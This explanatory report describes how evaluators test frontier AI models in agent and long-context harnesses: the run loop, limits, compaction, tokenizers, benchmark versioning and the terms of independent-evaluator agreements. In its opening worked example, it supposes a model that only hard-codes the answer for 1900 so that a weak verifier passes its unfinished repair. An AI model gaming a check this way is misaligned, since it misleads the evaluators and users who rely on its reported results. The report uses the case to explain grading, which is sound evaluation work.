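# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models under common agent and long-context harnesses

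## What a harness is and why evaluators standardise it

Independent evaluators test AI models that they did not develop. They include university groups, non-profit institutes and companies that publish benchmark results, and they concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Much of their testing now uses tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program or reproducing the analysis behind a scientific paper, and questions whose answers lie somewhere in a very large body of text. Both kinds of test need software around the model, called a harness, to give it the task, carry out commands and decide when to stop. The harness's design can change the score, though studies disagree about how much.

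A *model* here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and outputs text. It reads and writes in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one, and its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each one. A model cannot open a file or run a program on its own. It can output a command as text, but other software has to execute the command and return the result.

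### One task, from prompt to grade

Suppose a benchmark task is to fix a bug in a code repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project. One test, which checks that February 1900 had 28 days, fails because the project's calendar function returns 29. The function treats every fourth year as a leap year, but most century years are not leap years.

The harness starts by placing a fresh copy of the repository in an isolated environment. It then assembles the first prompt from general instructions, a description of the bug, and a list of available tools, such as one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's first output might be a command to run the project's tests. The harness executes it and adds the result to the *transcript*, the record of instructions, model outputs and tool results. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the harness sends back the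 growing transcript each time. Over the next few calls, the model opens the calendar file, edits it and runs the test again. The attempt ends when the model outputs a message that the work is done or the harness reaches its limit on steps, time or tokens. A *run* is one attempt at one task by one model in one harness.

Evaluators then grade the result. For a task like this one, they use a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the repair works. Suppose the model's edit does nothing except return 28 for the year 1900. The run passes if the verifier repeats only the original test, but fails if it also includes a hidden test for February 2100. Where no program can check the result, as with a written report, evaluators often use a second language model, an *LLM judge*, to grade it. The leaderboard score is the share of tasks passed.

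Choices in the harness could have flipped that grade too, even with the same model and task. A harness that returns only the last fifty lines of test output may cut off the line that identifies the faulty function. A five-step limit might end the run before the model makes the edit. On a longer job, the transcript can outgrow the context window, so the harness has to drop or summarise the earlier parts, and a summary can leave out a file name the model needs.

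In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an *agent* as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. They divide the harness into six components: what the model can observe, how its context is assembled, the loop that controls its steps, the actions available to it, the store of files and state, and a layer that verifies and restrains what it does. They argue that performance is a property of the pair. A published score also depends on the grader, g, and the settings, s, which include how much the model reasons before acting and how many attempts it gets. The score on a given benchmark is therefore a function of all four, score(M, H, s, g), and a headline that names only the model omits the harness, settings and grader.

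The meaning of "harness" varies. In the broad sense that is now common, it is the software that runs a model through a task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the outer software that starts virtual machines, launches the runs and collects the results. It uses "scaffold" for the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model work on a task, all of which the broad sense of "harness" includes.

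Tests on long documents also need a harness, though often a much simpler one that may offer no tools. It loads the documents, places the question, and collects the answer. The choices that matter are which documents to include, what order to put them in, and how much of the context window they fill.

### Three ways to compare models

The cleanest comparison puts every model in a common harness. The evaluator holds H, s and g as fixed as possible and swaps M. Apart from chance, the difference between two scores, score(M₁, H, s, g) − score(M₂, H, s, g), then comes from the models. It shows only which model does better in this harness, because both scores still depend on H. A harness whose tools happen to suit M₁ will favour M₁, which is the main argument for fitting a harness to each model instead.

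An evaluator can also run each model in its native harness, the one its developer builds for it. Anthropic makes Claude Code for its Claude models, and OpenAI makes Codex for its own. This comparison is useful to a programmer choosing a coding product, because they will use the model and harness together. But both the model and the harness differ between products, so if one product wins by six points, the evaluator can't tell how much of the lead comes from each.

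Most people first see a different kind of score, one that developers report for their own models under conditions they chose themselves. Such a score shows what the developer obtained from its model with the harness and settings it thought best. This is useful, because the developer knows its model better than anyone and has every reason to get the most out of it. But two developers' scores are hard to compare, because any of the four terms may differ between them. The number of attempts alone can hide a real difference between models. A model with an even chance of solving each task scores 50 per cent if it gets one attempt per task. If it gets five independent attempts and a task counts as solved when any of them works, the same model scores about 97 per cent. A careful reader can at least see the problem when the conditions are given in a footnote, but without them a gap between two companies'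 scores supports no conclusion about which model is better.

### Why standardisation became pressing

The harness mattered less for tests made of short questions. In a multiple-choice exam it does little more than present the question and read off the answer, and shared software such as HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness already did this. Guo and colleagues report that the leading models then neared the maximum score on question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU, while tests of multi-step work still showed differences between them. Evaluators' interest moved to these multi-step tests, in which the harness does the most.

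Common practice did not change with it. Kapoor and colleagues, a group centred on Princeton University, chose nine agent benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and nine models that were current in 2025. Before their large-scale evaluation, which came to 21,730 runs, they reviewed earlier results for the same benchmarks and models. Only two of the nine benchmarks had been run with the same harness on four or more of the models. For AssistantBench, a set of web errands, they found no earlier results for any of their twelve model configurations, counting a model at two levels of reasoning as two. For SciCode, which asks for implementations of scientific algorithms, earlier work had tested nine of the twelve only as language models without tools.

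This count covers only the literature up to 2025 and one group's selection of benchmarks. But the benchmarks were prominent, and the group chose them from a survey of thirty because it thought they measured what they were meant to measure. For seven of the nine, there were no published results for four or more of the models under one harness.

Neglect is part of the explanation, but the work is also tedious and easy to get wrong. Before the group built its shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, and running one serially could take several more. Existing agents often had support for particular models hard-coded. Developers' APIs accept different parameters for the same function, and they change. Several harnesses broke when OpenAI removed one argument from the API for its o3 and o4-mini models.

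The failures that worry me — or should worry anyone reading a leaderboard — are the silent ones.

A harness can mishandle one model's output format and record a failed run without reporting an error, and the result then looks exactly like a weak model's.

Cost was the other reason. A single run can consume hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in September 2025 the most expensive model in the group's study cost 150 times as much per input token as the cheapest. *About HAL*, the project's statement of purpose, asks what it means for an agent to be 1 per cent more accurate and ten times more expensive. Readers cannot answer that from a leaderboard that lists only accuracy, and costs are comparable only if evaluators record them the same way for every model.

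### What "independent" can mean

A common harness removes one source of unfairness, but it does not determine who operates the harness or on what terms. An evaluator's independence depends on who runs the test, who pays, who chooses the settings, and who can delay or cut the published result. An evaluator may be fully independent in one of these respects and have very little independence in another.

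In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators assess safety issues, such as deception and the monitoring of models, and produce reports rather than rankings. However, the companies and evaluators wrote down unusually explicit terms that are relevant to any outside test.

In September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that publish model comparisons, signed in a personal capacity. Under the conditions, an evaluator may accept an ordinary fee, but a frontier AI company may not own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026),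 published the same day, announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

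Not everyone accepts that refusing a fee makes an evaluator independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's own members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for third-party evaluations, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also argues that evaluators who hope for access next year have a reason to be gentle this year, which rules about fees cannot prevent. Such ties give readers a reason to want results that others can check, though they do not show that any particular score is wrong. Public benchmarks have an advantage over private assessments here. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, released the logs of all their runs, so sceptics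 can inspect the transcripts rather than trust the evaluators.

Control over the method is harder to see from outside. OpenAI says outside teams applied their own methods to early versions of its models in its earlier external tests. In the pilot, Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff who take part. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, similarly sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but within one selected training run and agreed limits on access. On a leaderboard, whoever chooses the harness, reasoning level and number of attempts has the equivalent control.

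Publication terms differ most. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic said that it had given a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, also let the company request redactions. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, says that OpenAI may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain in public how any cuts affect its conclusions. That right is valuable because readers who know that something is missing can take it into account when judging the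 conclusions.

Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish anything about the results on that model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The forum's letter would allow only time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access comparable to an employee's. Transluce states that its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised. A university group that tests models through the public API needs no such agreement and has no redactions to negotiate, but it can test only models that the developer has released.

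## How a common agent harness runs a model

Whatever terms an evaluator has agreed with a developer, the test itself comes down to the loop in the calendar example. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), a study of four models in five coding harnesses, uses the word "cooperation" for the way a model and a harness work through it together. With the isolated environment, or sandbox, at the start and the grader at the end, a whole run fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

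```
sandbox    = start(task.environment)
transcript = [general instructions, task description]

repeat:
    if steps, tokens or time have run out: stop
    output = model(view(transcript))
    add output to transcript
    action = parse(output)
    if action is unreadable:
        add an error message to transcript
    else if action is "finish":
        stop
    else:
        result = execute(action, sandbox)
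        add result to transcript

score = grade(final state of sandbox)
```

The function `view` selects the text the model receives for its next step. In the simplest harness it returns the entire transcript, and in others it shortens or summarises the older part. `parse` turns the model's output into something the harness can execute, and a capable model can lose points here because of formatting errors. If the model outputs two commands when the format requires exactly one, a strict harness may end the run, while a lenient one returns an error message and the model uses another call on the same step.

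The grader usually checks the sandbox and ignores the transcript, so the score can depend on what the harness does when a run reaches a limit. Suppose the model in the calendar example has corrected the leap-year rule and is running one last check when time runs out. The repair passes if the harness submits the repository as it stands, but scores zero if the harness counts every timed-out run as a failure. When time runs out in its runs of FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to real open-source projects, Artificial Analysis grades the repository as the agent left it.

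### Four designs

Most of these loops descend from ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes a thought and then an action, the harness carries out the action and appends the result as an observation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer. In the original question-answering experiments, the model's only actions were to search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the current page, and finish. People now use "ReAct" loosely for any loop of this shape.

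mini-SWE-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, and it strips the idea down about as far as it will go. The model has one tool, bash, the standard command line. According to mini-SWE-agent's own description, every command runs independently, so a change of directory in one command has no effect on the next, and each step simply adds to the messages that the model gets. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, went through the control flow of an early version. Its instructions demanded a written thought followed by exactly one block of bash, which is ReAct with a single action. Badly formatted output and commands that ran too long produced an error message, and the loop went on. A run ended when a command's output began with a fixed completion marker, or when the run hit its limit on cost or steps.

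That early version read the command from the model's ordinary text, so it worked with practically any model. It did not use the tool-calling interface, the structured format in which most current models request tools. In mini-SWE-agent's notes for researchers, the team argued that special tools and interfaces had mattered in 2024, but that a year later more capable models no longer needed most of them. SWE-bench adopted the harness for its "Bash Only" leaderboard because the main leaderboard had filled with elaborate systems and no longer compared models on equal terms.

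Terminus 2 also has one tool, which lets the model send keystrokes to tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session open. The model can scroll through output, move around a menu with the arrow keys or open a second shell. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a text terminal, built Terminus 2 and describes it in Harbor's *Terminus-2* as a neutral test bed. The control logic runs outside the task's container. Terminal-Bench (2025), which introduced the first Terminus, explains that some tasks have deliberately broken installations or faulty networking, so a harness that has to run inside the container may not start. The default limit of a million turns is effectively no limit. According to a SkillsMP guide to modifying the harness, Terminus 2 prompts the model to confirm that the work is done before accepting it.

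"Neutral" here means the designers had no particular model in mind. Keystrokes probably don't suit every model equally well, since a model trained extensively to issue single commands may have had little training in operating a live terminal.

Stirrup is Artificial Analysis's own harness, and its tools change with the benchmark. For AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work on thousands of source files, the model gets a tool for running code, an image viewer if it can take in images, and two ways to end the run. One submits the deliverables, and the harness checks that the file paths exist. The other abandons the task with a stated reason, and the instructions allow the model to use it only when the work is impossible, not when it is hard. GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, adds web search and a tool for fetching web pages. An evaluator who wanted to repeat either test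 would therefore need Stirrup's configuration for that benchmark as well as the harness itself.

| Harness | Tools | Does shell state carry over? | Limits | How the model ends a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, in Artificial Analysis's terminal tests | bash | No | 500 or 1,000 steps; 30 seconds per command by default | Outputs a completion marker through a command |
| Terminus 2, default settings | tmux session | Yes | One million turns, plus any limit the task sets | Declares completion and confirms it |
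| Stirrup, in AA-Briefcase | Code execution, image viewer | No | 500 turns; 20 minutes per command | Calls a finish or an abandon tool |

Prompts differ between harnesses as much as tools do. Stirrup's instructions for AA-Briefcase, which are several hundred words long, warn the model that the network is permanently off, explain how to recognise a network failure so that it does not keep retrying, and advise it to use absolute file paths because nothing carries over between commands. A model in a harness with fewer instructions has to discover all this by trial and error, which uses up steps.

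### The software that launches the runs

Harbor and Inspect start the sandboxes, launch hundreds of runs in parallel and keep the records. Kapoor and colleagues reserved the word "harness" for this outer layer.

In Harbor, which the Terminal-Bench team also built, a task is a folder with an instruction, a container environment and a test script. Harbor calls the program that attempts the task an "agent" and lets users swap it for another. It has built-in support for Terminus 2, mini-SWE-agent and native harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Some control the container from outside, but most are installed inside it. A single command specifies the benchmark, harness, model and number of attempts. The example in Terminal-Bench's instructions runs Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with five attempts per task. Changing one word in the command runs the same benchmark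 in a different harness, so "run on Harbor" could describe either a common-harness comparison or a native one.

Harbor converts the records of the main harnesses to a common transcript format, with every action, result, token count and cost. When Terminus 2 summarises a long run, it stores all the main steps in one file by default, as if they were one continuous conversation. But the model's context restarts at the summary, so someone checking the transcript afterwards cannot reconstruct from that file what the model's context contained. A second setting avoids this by splitting the record at each summary.

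Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the work similarly. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. The solver can be Inspect's built-in ReAct-style agent, which loops until the model calls a submit tool, or something else, so here too a reader who knows only the framework's name knows little about the conditions under which the model worked.

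### A worked case: Terminal-Bench 4.0 at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis tests each model three times on each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, for a total of 198 runs per model. The tasks cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with the harness's default prompts, the bash tool and a limit of 500 steps. The harness does not compact the transcript, so the model gets all of it at every step. Each task's definition sets its time limit and the sandbox's computing resources.

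When a run ends, a separate container that the agent could not access grades the results. A task passes only if all its tests pass, and a verifier that exceeds its own time limit counts as a failure. The score is pass@1 over the three repeats, so a task solved once in three attempts counts as a third. Each of the 198 runs accounts for about half a percentage point. In late November 2026, three points, or about six runs, separated the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

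Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 4.1. Under the numbering rules set out with the 4.0 release, a change in the first number means that something in the agent's environment has changed, such as a task, a prompt or a time limit, and evaluators have to run everything again. A change in the second number means that only the grading has changed, so they can regrade old runs. Artificial Analysis lists 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers, and keeps it separate from 4.0. Regrading is possible because, according to Terminal-Bench's account of version 3.0, the files an agent produced are saved and later loaded into the verifier's container. The same run can still score differently under 4.0 and 4.1, because a corrected test may pass work that the old one rejected.

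### Limits, and the models they hurt

Every run needs a limit, since a stuck model can otherwise continue indefinitely at the evaluator's expense. Applying the same limit to every model can still disadvantage some more than others.

Suppose two hypothetical models can solve the same tasks. Model A reasons at length before each action and needs 300 steps of 2,000 output tokens each, or 600,000 tokens in total. Model B produces less output per step and needs 600 steps of 500 tokens each, or 300,000 in total. A cap of 500 steps would stop only model B before it finished, while a budget of 400,000 output tokens would stop only model A. An evaluator could therefore reverse the models' ranking by switching from one limit to the other, without changing the tasks or the tools.

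On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4 per cent, but the Claude model used more tokens and took fewer actions. Two weaker models from the same companies differed in the same way. Each model ran in its developer's native harness, so some of the difference may come from Claude Code and Codex. Even so, a step cap would probably constrain the OpenAI models more, and a token cap would probably constrain Anthropic's more.

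Token limits can apply to a single output or to the whole run. In its leaderboard run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it sometimes failed because a single output exceeded the maximum. The Terminal-Bench team had not turned on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and thought that doing so might have helped. The budget for a whole run can also be too small, and METR (2026) listed as a limitation of its own comparison that it might not have given Codex and Claude Code enough tokens.

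A limit on elapsed time makes scores depend on factors unrelated to the model's ability, such as the speed of the developer's servers that day or the number of processors in the sandbox. Terminal-Bench (2026) found eight tasks in an earlier version where at least one valid approach could not consistently finish within the resources provided. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) had already reported that the sandbox's configuration alone could shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they need, then choosing a setting that no longer affects the results. It set the limit at eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

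Combined with Artificial Analysis's cap of 500 steps, an eight-hour limit allows an average of 57.6 seconds per step. A model that averages less than that, counting both the time it takes to generate output and the time its commands take to run, will reach the step limit first, while a slower model will run out of time first. A drawback of generous limits is that they give full credit to a model that takes seven hours on a job another finishes in one, though whether that is unfair depends on what the reader wants to know.

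The time limit on a single command gets the least attention and varies the most. mini-SWE-agent's default is 30 seconds, as Artificial Analysis notes for Terminal-Bench-Science, where it allows 1,000 steps. Its Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs follow the same defaults. EvalScope, another evaluation package, uses 60 seconds and 250 steps when it runs mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, while Stirrup allows 20 minutes in AA-Briefcase. If a task involves training a small neural network for ten minutes, a model with a 30-second limit has to start the job in the background and check on it later, which takes a few extra steps. A model that runs the job directly will see it fail and may conclude that the code is wrong. For FrontierCode, Stirrup removes this problem by letting every command continue in the background.

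The limit a run hits can also depend more on the harness than on the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared harnesses on two models and found that each harness had its own pattern of failure with both. Runs in OpenHands-SDK tended to use up their turns, while runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. If a table lists timeouts by model from only one harness, readers could easily mistake the harness's effects for the models' weaknesses.

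### How a transcript outgrows its window

Because the harness resends the transcript at every step, the total amount of text it sends grows much faster than the transcript does. Suppose the instructions and task take *a* = 2,000 tokens, and each step adds *d* = 1,500 tokens of output and results. The prompt at step *n* is then

*P(n)* = *a* + *d*(*n* − 1),

and the total that the model takes in over *N* steps is

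*T(N)* = *aN* + *dN*(*N* − 1)/2.

At step 100 the prompt has 150,500 tokens, and the model has processed about 7.6 million in total. At step 500 the prompt would have 750,500 tokens and the total would be about 188 million, roughly 25 times as much for five times the steps. Developers usually charge less for text they have just processed and stored, but part of the charge still grows with the square of the number of steps.

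The context window sets a harder limit. At step 133, the prompt fills a 200,000-token window and leaves no space for a reply. A model with that window could reach the 500-step cap only if it added fewer than about 400 tokens per step, but a model with a million-token window reaches it with room to spare. In a harness without compaction, the 500-step cap may therefore limit one model while another runs out of context before reaching it.

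Longer transcripts are also associated with more failures, even well before the context window is full. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) ran several models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that people had checked for clarity. Successful runs typically stayed below 20,000 tokens, and longer runs succeeded less often. This does not show that length itself causes failures, because hard bugs take more steps and would produce long transcripts and low success rates even if models handled long text perfectly.

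A harness can make room in the context window by *trimming*, which deletes or shortens old material by a fixed rule. Harnesses usually trim command output, because a test log from forty steps ago is long and mostly out of date. Trimming is predictable and takes little compute, but it can delete an error message that still matters. A harness can instead have a model summarize the old material. Both methods are forms of *compaction*.

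Terminus 2 uses an elaborate version of the second method. When fewer than 8,000 tokens of the window remain free, it pauses the run and makes a model call to summarise the history. A second call gets only the summary and produces questions about important information that seems to be missing. A third call gets the history, the summary and the questions, and answers the questions. The run then resumes with the instructions, the task, the summary, and the questions and answers in place of the old transcript. In the numerical example, with a 200,000-token window, this would first happen at step 128.

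Terminus 2 can start summarising too late, because one long result may use up the last 10,000 free tokens in the context window. It then removes the most recent exchanges until a summary will fit, and summarises the rest. If the summary fails, Terminus 2 tries a simpler one. If that fails too, the model continues with only its instructions, the task and the current state of the terminal. It loses the history of the run, but the files it has edited are still in the sandbox.

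Without compaction, an evaluator has an exact record of the model's input in the transcript, and no summary affects the score. But long tasks then favour models with large context windows, and programmers rarely work without compaction because the coding products they use include it. Experiments are needed to measure how much the choice affects scores.

### One harness in two configurations

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) used a single harness, Yuj, and changed only one package of settings. Most comparisons of harnesses change everything at once, from the prompts to the tools.

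In the control configuration, the model gets the full conversation in time order, and the run stops when the conversation no longer fits in the context window, even if the repair is unfinished. The treatment has three parts. The main one shortens old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. The newest four results stay whole, and older ones keep only their beginning and end, within a character limit that halves each time a result's age doubles. The task and the model's own replies stay unchanged. The second part uses fixed rules, with no model call, to detect stalled work, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit. The harness then prompts the model to try something else. The third part is a few safeguards against predictable problems, including one that puts test commands into the expected form.

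In one saved run on a bug in Django, a web framework, the detector found a loop in which the model had not edited any source file, and the harness prompted the model to change its approach. Later, as the context window filled, the harness cut a tool result from 26,684 characters to 512 but kept the complete result in its own records.

The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that Lewis ran locally in a compressed, four-bit version. Lewis ran each task once per configuration, with the same tools, context window and grader. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer software tasks, and FeatureBench, where the agent has to build new features. Lewis kept the windows small to create context pressure, using 20,480 tokens for the main Verified comparison. The Pro tasks were ones that had needed a lot of reading in an earlier run. Managing the transcript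 ought to help under these conditions.

Lewis counted complete solutions and also measured partial repair, the share of a task's failing tests that passed after the patch. A patch that fixes seven of ten failing tests scores 70 per cent for partial repair but does not count as a complete solution.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Window, tokens | Solved: control → treatment | Mean share of failing tests repaired |
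|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (169) | 20,480 | 43 → 72 | 28% → 49% |
| SWE-bench Verified (169) | 43,008 | 76 → 87 | 54% → 60% |
| SWE-bench Verified (169) | 262,144 | 102 → 101 | 69% → 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro (316) | 49,152 | 31 → 72 | 15% → 33% |
| SWE-bench Pro (316) | 262,144 | 101 → 99 | 45% → 45% |
| FeatureBench (183) | 47,104 | 2 → 3 | 11% → 20% |
| FeatureBench (183) | 262,144 | 5 → 5 | 24% → 31% |

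On SWE-bench Verified with the smallest window, the treatment raised the share of solved tasks from 25 to 43 per cent. It solved 34 tasks that the control did not and missed five that the control solved. With the largest window, the advantage disappeared on both SWE-bench sets, though the Verified result is still consistent with a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

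FeatureBench was the exception, as the treatment still repaired more tests in the large context window, where running out of space cannot explain the gain. The detector or the safeguards may have helped, but the evidence is weak. The comparison used an earlier version of the treatment and a later, corrected version of the control, and the gain was no longer statistically significant when Lewis grouped the tasks by repository.

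Lewis then tried the same settings on three more models, using the 169 Verified tasks and the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks under the control to 53 under the treatment, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Nemotron's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. The order of the four models stayed the same, but Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral shrank from ten tasks to one.

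On Verified in the tight window, the treated runs used 6,517 model turns and 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with 3,280 turns and 37.8 million tokens for the control runs. On Pro, the tokens tripled. Tokens per solved task rose by a little over a quarter on Verified and a third on Pro. These increases follow from the design, because a control run ends when its window is full while a treated run continues. Part of the gain, perhaps most of it, may therefore come simply from being able to continue. Lewis did not test a stronger baseline, such as a control that discarded its oldest results or replaced them with a model-written summary.

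The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the three parts of the treatment. On Verified in the tight window, shortening took place in 140 of the 169 runs and the harness responded to stalled work in only 31, which may suggest that shortening mattered more than the detector. On Pro, the harness responded to stalled work in about half the runs, so the detector may have mattered more there. Each task was run only once per configuration, so it is unknown how much the results would vary on a repeat. Lewis chose the settings during earlier development, partly on tasks from the same benchmark families, which could make the treatment look somewhat better than it is.

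Before the main comparison, Lewis checked that the control was a reasonable harness. With GPT-5.5 on all 500 Verified tasks, untreated Yuj and mini-SWE-agent gave the same outcome 87.6 per cent of the time. This similarity is relevant to Artificial Analysis's set-up, which also sends the full transcript and compacts nothing. Its windows are usually far larger than 20,480 tokens, but its runs can last for hundreds of steps. All four models in the experiment were compressed open-weight models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models. Lewis's measure of pressure, the share of control runs that fill the window, still applies to them. In the 262,144-token comparisons, that share was below 1 per cent, and the treatment made no visible difference to the number of solved tasks.

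## How long-context tests give documents to a model

In Lewis's experiment, the transcript grew step by step until it filled the context window, but a long-context test fills much of the window with the first message. The test usually involves only one call and no loop to design, so the evaluator mostly decides how to build that message.

AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis (2025) built and runs, tests reasoning across several long documents. One question comes with a set of 2023 press releases from two data-centre companies, Equinix and Digital Realty. The model must find the company and quarter in which operating income fell 13.5 per cent from the previous quarter, then give the company's adjusted EBITDA, a common measure of operating profit, for that quarter. The correct answer is Equinix, $901 million.

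The evaluator first has to decide which documents to include. A prompt with only the relevant release would be short and fairly easy. Including the other quarters and the other company adds about 80,000 tokens or more of very similar tables, with many plausible but wrong figures. The order also matters because it determines how far the relevant release is from the question. AA-LCR specifies the order in a list that isn't chronological. Digital Realty's first quarter comes first, followed by Equinix's third quarter and then its first.

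The question can go before the documents or after them. In the usual design, what a language model computes for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Putting the question first therefore lets the model process the press releases in light of it, but the question is then some 95,000 tokens back when the answer begins. AA-LCR puts the question last, so the model processes the releases without it. This order also saves money, because five questions share this set of releases and the discount for recently processed text can apply to the releases for every question after the first.

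Some models' context windows will be too small for the whole set of documents. The evaluator can leave those models out, cut the text or summarise it. Cutting is probably the worst choice for a comparison, because models with larger windows still receive the full text. Trimming from the end removes the question, and trimming from the start may remove the only document with the answer. AA-LCR leaves out models with windows under 128,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

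### Why length needs a common tokenizer

The amount of text in 100,000 tokens depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. One tokenizer might keep "bereavement" whole while another splits it into three pieces. Token counts can differ even more for tables of figures, program code and languages other than English.

Suppose model A's tokenizer averages 1.25 tokens per word on a set of reports, and model B's averages 1.6.

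| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the same 75,000 words | 93,750 | 120,000 |
| Words in 100,000 of the model's own tokens | 80,000 | 62,500 |

If an evaluator used each model's own tokenizer to build a "100,000-token test", model B would have 22 per cent less text to search than model A. Model B's test would be easier, but the evaluator would report both scores under the same label.

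Artificial Analysis counts tokens with cl100k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI released for its GPT-4 generation of models, whichever model it is testing, so every model gets the same text. The count only indicates how long that text is.

The same text can take up a larger share of the window for one model than for another, even when its length is measured with a common tokenizer. The longest AA-LCR prompts have about 115,000 tokens by the common count. If a model's own tokenizer produces 15 per cent more, the same prompt has about 132,000 tokens, which exceeds a 128,000-token limit before the model begins to reason. A model could therefore meet the stated minimum and still fail on the longest questions.

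Costs, by contrast, need to be calculated from each provider's own token counts, because providers charge by their own tokenizers. Artificial Analysis uses the counts that providers report when it calculates the cost of running its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. It uses a standard tokenizer only in the rare cases where a provider reports no counts.

### Four kinds of question

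The oldest kind of long-context test, usually called "needle in a haystack", requires the model to find a planted fact. An evaluator might insert the sentence "The boathouse key is under the blue tile" into a long collection of essays on economics and ask where the key is. The sentence stands out because nothing else in the essays is about boathouses. The evaluator repeats the test with longer collections and with the sentence at different depths, and maps where the model fails. Chroma's *Context Rot* points out that this is a simple retrieval task, and that near-perfect scores on it led people to assume that models handle long inputs equally well in general. The test is now obsolete as a way to compare frontier models.

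RULER, a 2024 benchmark, made the needle-in-a-haystack test harder. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) includes two of its tasks. The first uses questions that a single short passage answers, and the second uses questions that need facts from more than one passage. In both, the harness mixes the necessary passages with distractors from the same dataset and grades by matching the text of the answer. The distractors look much like the necessary passages, which is closer to a search that returns ten documents when only two are relevant. But the passages and answers are short, so most of the difficulty is still in finding the right passages.

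A second kind of question tests whether the model can keep track of several similar items. For example, a long conversation might contain eight short poems about rain, scattered among other requests, and the model must reproduce the fifth poem exactly. Finding the word "rain" doesn't help much, since it leads to all eight. The model has to track the poems' order and avoid mixing in lines from the others. A program can grade the answer by comparing it with the original poem.

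Questions that combine documents are closer to office work. In one AA-LCR question, the model must find the difference in stockholders' equity, at the end of June 2023, between the company listed on Nasdaq and the one listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It has to work out which company trades where, find the equity figure in each company's accounts, and subtract to get about $5.6 billion.

The last kind replaces the documents with a graph, which is a set of points with links between them. The prompt lists the links, one per line and in no useful order. A tiny version might have these five:

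```
K7 -> M2
R9 -> B1
K7 -> R9
M2 -> T4
R9 -> T4
```

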